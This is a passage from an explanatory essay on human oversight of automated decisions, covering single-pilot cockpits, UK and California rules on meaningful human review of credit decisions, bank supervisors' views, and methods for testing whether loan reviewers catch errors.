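Manufacturers could make their aircraft more attractive to airlines by reducing the number of pilots needed to fly them. In 2021 Reuters reported that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on letting one pilot fly the A350 alone during long cruises, though the airline said it had not committed to using the system. After the EASA study, Airbus said that it foresaw "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", which commits it to at least one pilot but not to a specific number.

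The savings may be small. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that Europe would extend pilots' maximum working hours to suit solo cruising, and without that change they expected no economic benefit. Even if an airline saved €3,000 by using one fewer pilot on a flight with 300 passengers, it could cut each fare by only €10.

Pilots' unions have jobs to protect. The transport workers' federation, ITF, is fairly open about this in *Safety Starts With 2*, which calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns of job losses in the cabin, on the ground and in control towers. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, quotes the EASA study but goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety, whereas the study found only that nobody has shown it can. The unions still have independent support on the present gaps, and their interest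 in the outcome doesn't weaken it.

### What passengers say

The bank UBS, which sells research to investors, surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017 about aircraft with no pilot at all. It had estimated that such aircraft could save the industry $35 billion a year. In the survey, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% said they were likely to. About half said they would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper. Younger people were more willing.

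In a 2018 Ipsos poll for the Air Line Pilots Association, an American union, about four in five people agreed that two pilots working together are best equipped to handle an emergency. The result suited the union, and the question didn't measure whether people would fly with one pilot. Someone can think two pilots are better and still board an aircraft with one, just as people fly with airlines they don't consider the safest.

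Winter, Rice and colleagues studied arrangements closer to the real proposals in *Indian and American consumer perceptions of cockpit configuration policy* (2015). They asked people in India and the United States about flights with one or both pilots working from the ground. People were generally less willing to fly when pilots were not in the cockpit.

None of these surveys covered flights on which the second pilot is asleep a few metres away, the only arrangement that manufacturers hope to introduce soon. EASA's researchers surveyed pilots, not passengers. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* describes another EASA survey, also of people working in aviation, in which about two-thirds of respondents had reservations about AI.

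### Whether passengers' preferences follow the evidence

The EASA study's findings support passengers' preference for two pilots but can't explain it, because the surveys came years before the study. Passengers may have guessed correctly that a second pilot catches mistakes. They may also just find a human presence comforting, as the savings bank's customers did when a banker passed on an AI's advice.

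The difference would matter if monitoring and automatic landing made solo cruising as safe as flying with two pilots awake. If people's preferences followed the evidence, their objections should fade as they learned this. A survey could test it by describing flights with different accident rates and different numbers of pilots. If most people still refused the flight with one pilot when it was safer, an airline would have trouble selling tickets for it, but their refusal would be a poor reason for a regulator to ban it.

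Preferences could also mislead in the other direction. Passengers can't see who is awake in the cockpit, and booking sites don't normally show crew size. If regulators ever allowed one pilot to fly alone during cruise while the other slept, passengers would still see two uniformed pilots and hear both their names over the loudspeaker, and the airline could truthfully promise two pilots on every flight.

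## Rules that say what counts as meaningful review

A bank's promise of human review can be truthful but uninformative. Lawmakers in Britain and regulators in California have tried to address this by defining what a person must do for a decision to count legally as more than automated.

### Britain allows automation, with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22 and its exceptions for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article. A lender can now automate most credit decisions without needing those exceptions, if it gives applicants certain safeguards. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

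The rules are still stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. To automate a decision that uses them, an organisation needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. An organisation also can't automate a significant decision if it justifies using the data by a "recognised legitimate interest", one of the public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance.

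If an automated system refuses someone an ordinary loan, that person must be able to learn about the decision, put their side, have a human intervene and contest the result. These rights apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so on paper a token approval step no longer removes them. The Act also gives lenders less reason to add a token reviewer, because the only use for one now is to avoid these safeguards.

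The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone deciding whether a review was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations, with Parliament's approval, so a future government could tighten the test or declare a very light review sufficient. The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision is not entirely automated if a person had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so an official who could have opened a file but never did would apparently meet the test.

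*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is more specific. The ICO wants a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
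- take into account the relevant data behind the decision

The ICO expects meaningful human review of every decision. If a bank checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still automated. Designing the system or typing in the applicant's details doesn't count as involvement. Firms should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The ICO also plans to draw on the guidance for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

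The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is fairly undemanding. An HR manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness. The ICO doesn't say how long this took or whether the manager asked why the employee was late. A loan officer can't check a credit score at a glance the way a manager can check a clocking-in record.

Firms evidently need more help than this. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to an article published by Chambers, a legal directory, the ICO also found that employers using automated recruitment needed more safeguards than they seemed to have.

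### California puts the conditions in the rule

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its test into the regulations themselves. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

That part covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

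If a business doesn't meet these conditions, people have a right to be notified before it uses the technology, to opt out, and to learn how the technology reached its result. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. Lowenstein Sandler (2025), another law firm, notes that the person hearing the appeal must also understand the output and have the authority to change the decision.

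The agency's first draft also included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have covered many systems with a real reviewer. The agency narrowed the definition after public comments, to focus on a riskier use of the technology and simplify compliance, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

Critics told the agency that businesses would now escape the rules if a human had even "glancing involvement", as they believed employers had escaped New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Some asked it to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency refused, according to CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, because a reviewer who must analyse the output must already devote "the necessary time and resources" to it. That reading is sensible, but it would be easier to enforce if the agency had written it into the rule.

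The agency also rejected a request from businesses to let a protocol replace review of each result. It called its definition "a clear performance-based standard", but all three conditions concern what reviewers know, do and may decide, rather than how well they perform (for example, how many mistakes they catch).

Much of finance and health care falls outside California's rules. According to Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, the state's privacy law does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, or to much of what credit agencies do. It also exempts medical information and many health care providers covered by federal or state medical privacy law. The CPPA also dropped insurance from its list of significant decisions.

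The financial exemption applies to certain data rather than to banks as a whole. As Vixio points out, a bank must still comply for its other data, which would normally include data about its job applicants.

### Ninety seconds per refusal

Suppose a loan officer reviews every refusal before the letter goes out and has 90 seconds for each. The bank has trained her to read the score, and she may reverse any refusal. Her screen shows the score, the main reasons for it and a link to the full application.

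| Requirement | Britain (ICO draft) | California | The officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the output | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Can change the decision | Yes | Yes | Passes, unless managers punish reversals |
| Acts before the decision takes effect | Yes | Yes, except on appeal | Passes |
| Considers other relevant information | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Has a minimum time | No | No | No test to pass |

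Most people read about 240 words a minute, so she could read about 360 words. That is enough to notice that a payslip shows €3,000 a month where the form shows €300, but she couldn't read three months of bank statements and a letter explaining a missed payment.

Her review would therefore probably be meaningful for a simple file but not a complicated one. A regulator with good logs could make a strong case against the bank, particularly if they showed that she never opened the full applications, but might conclude that the bank had complied if the only evidence was its written procedure.

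The refused applicant keeps her four safeguards if the officer's review fails the British test but loses them if it passes, even though the officer may have missed the mistake in her file. In California the result may not matter, because the financial exemption will usually cover the data in an ordinary consumer loan application. For decisions that California's rules do cover, Wyrick Robbins advises businesses to consider adding human review so that the rules no longer apply. A business could follow that advice with either a careful reviewer or one who works as this officer does.

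### Why bank supervisors have doubts

Financial supervisors worry less about how to define the reviewer than about whether banks should rely on one. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, argued that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that they considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they use generative AI, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

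Part of the problem is the number of actions to review. Banks are starting to use AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum that relying on a human for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. If agents took 50,000 actions a day and each needed a 90-second review, a bank would need about 180 people reviewing them for seven hours a day. Banking Exchange quotes Breeden as saying that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" may be needed.

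Firms had already told the Bank of England (2026) in roundtables that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) describes bank leaders' concern about "automation complacency", in which bored workers miss the mistakes of a system that is usually right. An officer who reviews 40 refusals an hour will see a wrong one every two and a half hours, on average, if 1% of them are wrong. If the model improves and only 0.1% are wrong, she will see one every 25 hours of reviewing, and it is hard to stay alert for that long.

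Giving an executive responsibility for the process helps because an executive can retrain the model, move the cut-off or hire more officers. In June the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers adopting AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

But it is unclear what regulators expect such managers to do. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complains that recent findings on AI from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority do little to clarify this (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Investment Week, 2026). An executive who signs an annual statement about a model may know as little about its mistakes as an officer who clicks "confirm". An applicant refused because of somebody else's debt still needs a person to review her file.

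The Bank of England's AI Consortium, an industry group, treats human review as one control among several. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also list adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail, and decision records that others can audit. Using several controls seems more sensible than choosing between a reviewer and an accountable executive, and the executive should have to know whether the human review is effective.

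### What an effective reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either alone, which requires people to accept good outputs as well as override bad ones.

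They also say that the officer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be available. The 90-second officer has the information, since the application is one click away, but she probably won't notice what is in it. A lighter workload might help her notice a lot more, whereas more explanation on her screen would make little difference. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

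They add a third kind, compliance oversight, to the two described earlier, which cover single cases and the system as a whole. Compliance oversight gives someone the job of enforcing laws and contracts, for instance by ordering a hospital to have its model retrained.

They have turned the framework into a template that an organisation can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two people shared the oversight and that each might leave a problem for the other to handle.

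A bank would learn useful things from such an exercise, but it has to test its officers to find out how many wrong refusals they catch, and it could fill in every box honestly without doing so.

### How to test a reviewer

The most direct method is to plant errors. An auditor invents applications that the bank should accept, marks them as refused and mixes them in with the real files. If the officer reviews 160 files a day and two of them are fake, she will see 50 fakes in 25 working days. If she catches 30, her true detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The fakes should be rare, because someone who meets a mistake every few minutes will look harder than usual. The auditor should also include some odd-looking but correct refusals, to measure how often the officer reverses those.

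A bank could cheat on a test of its reviewers by planting only glaring errors, such as an applicant aged 240, or by warning officers and giving them fewer files that week. Officers may also learn to recognise the fakes. An outside auditor could make this harder by planting mistakes copied from refusals that the bank later reversed on appeal.

In a blind second decision, another officer judges the same file without seeing the first officer's answer or, ideally, the model's. The rate at which they agree needs some care. If two officers each confirmed 90% of refusals at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

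κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the officers agree on 88% of files, κ is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33, which means their agreement is only a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Two officers may agree because both made the same mistake, so a more experienced person has to examine at least some of the files they agree on. Banks could inflate agreement by choosing easy files or letting the second officer see the first one's notes. Colleagues who share an office may also prefer not to contradict each other.

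Time logs are the easiest evidence to collect. They can reveal an impossible pace, as they did for Cigna's doctors, but an average doesn't show how a reviewer divides her time. An officer who averages 90 seconds a file may spend 90 seconds on every file, or she may spend one minute on 90% of them and six minutes on the rest, which is a much better use of the same time if she picks the right ones. The log should therefore show how her time varies and which documents she opens, though officers can make their logs look better by opening documents they don't read.

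Override rates are much more useful alongside outcomes. Suppose officers reverse 400 of 10,000 refusals, and 360 of those borrowers repay. That 90% repayment rate means little until the bank knows how the other applicants would have done. To find out, the bank could lend €500 each to 100 people picked at random from the refusals that officers confirmed. If 60 repay, the officers are choosing better applicants than random selection would, and the 40 defaults would cost the bank at most €20,000. If 90 repay, the officers are doing no better than chance, and the bank is refusing far too many people.

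Banks can game this measure too, by setting the model's cut-off so strictly that officers have many obvious mistakes to reverse. The officers would look perceptive only because the bank had made the model worse.

Published appeal results let outsiders compare banks, provided each bank publishes its refusals and appeals as well as its reversals. The figures depend on what a bank counts as an appeal. Suppose 100 people complain about refusals and 70 are right. A bank that registers every complaint and reverses those 70 refusals reports an overturn rate of 70%. If it first settles 60 of the valid complaints by phone and registers only the other 40, it reports 25%. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count every request to reconsider a refusal, however the bank resolved it.

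### Compulsory trials and the objections to them

While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed making such tests compulsory. Developers of high-risk AI would have to run randomised trials of human oversight as part of the checks the Act requires before a system goes on the market. Under the proposal, lawmakers would also have to accept that oversight can't always work and that nobody should use a system in its current form if it has biases that reviewers can't prevent. The final Act requires human oversight but no such trials.

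The article gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car in 2018. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Training the operator to react faster would hardly have helped, so it makes sense to test the person and the system together. The article also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

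A bank could randomly assign the model's refusals to no review, a 90-second review by an officer, or a ten-minute review by an officer. Comparing the results would show whether review helps and whether more time is worth paying for.

The first objection is cost. The bank would need about 6,700 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 5% to 4%, and it would have to know the right answer to every one. At ten minutes a file, one group would take more than 1,100 hours. A small lender might never see that many refusals. But this is a reason for the developer to pay for a single test of the arrangement, and for each bank then to use cheaper checks. The officer who spends 90 seconds on each file would need only 75 minutes to review fifty planted files, though somebody also has to write them.

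Delay is harder to dismiss, because it can harm the people the review is supposed to protect. If a bank refuses 200 applications a day, reviewing each refusal for 90 seconds takes five hours of officers' time, and reviewing each for ten minutes takes 33 hours. Unless the bank hires more officers, applicants will wait. Trials can also delay the use of a better model. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions a month, and a new model would cut its error rate from 5% to 2%. Waiting six months for a trial would mean 1,800 more wrong decisions. Introducing the model in stages, as Utah does with prescriptions, would avoid some of them.

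Testing could also push reviewers to override decisions just to appear diligent. If a regulator treated a 5% override rate as a sign of real review, an officer who correctly reversed the 2% of refusals that were wrong would seem too passive. To reach 5%, she would have to reverse three more correct refusals in every 100, so three out of five of her overrides would be mistakes. She would probably choose small loans, where a default costs the bank least. A regulator can avoid encouraging this by setting no target for overrides and giving her as much credit for confirming a correct refusal as for reversing a wrong one.
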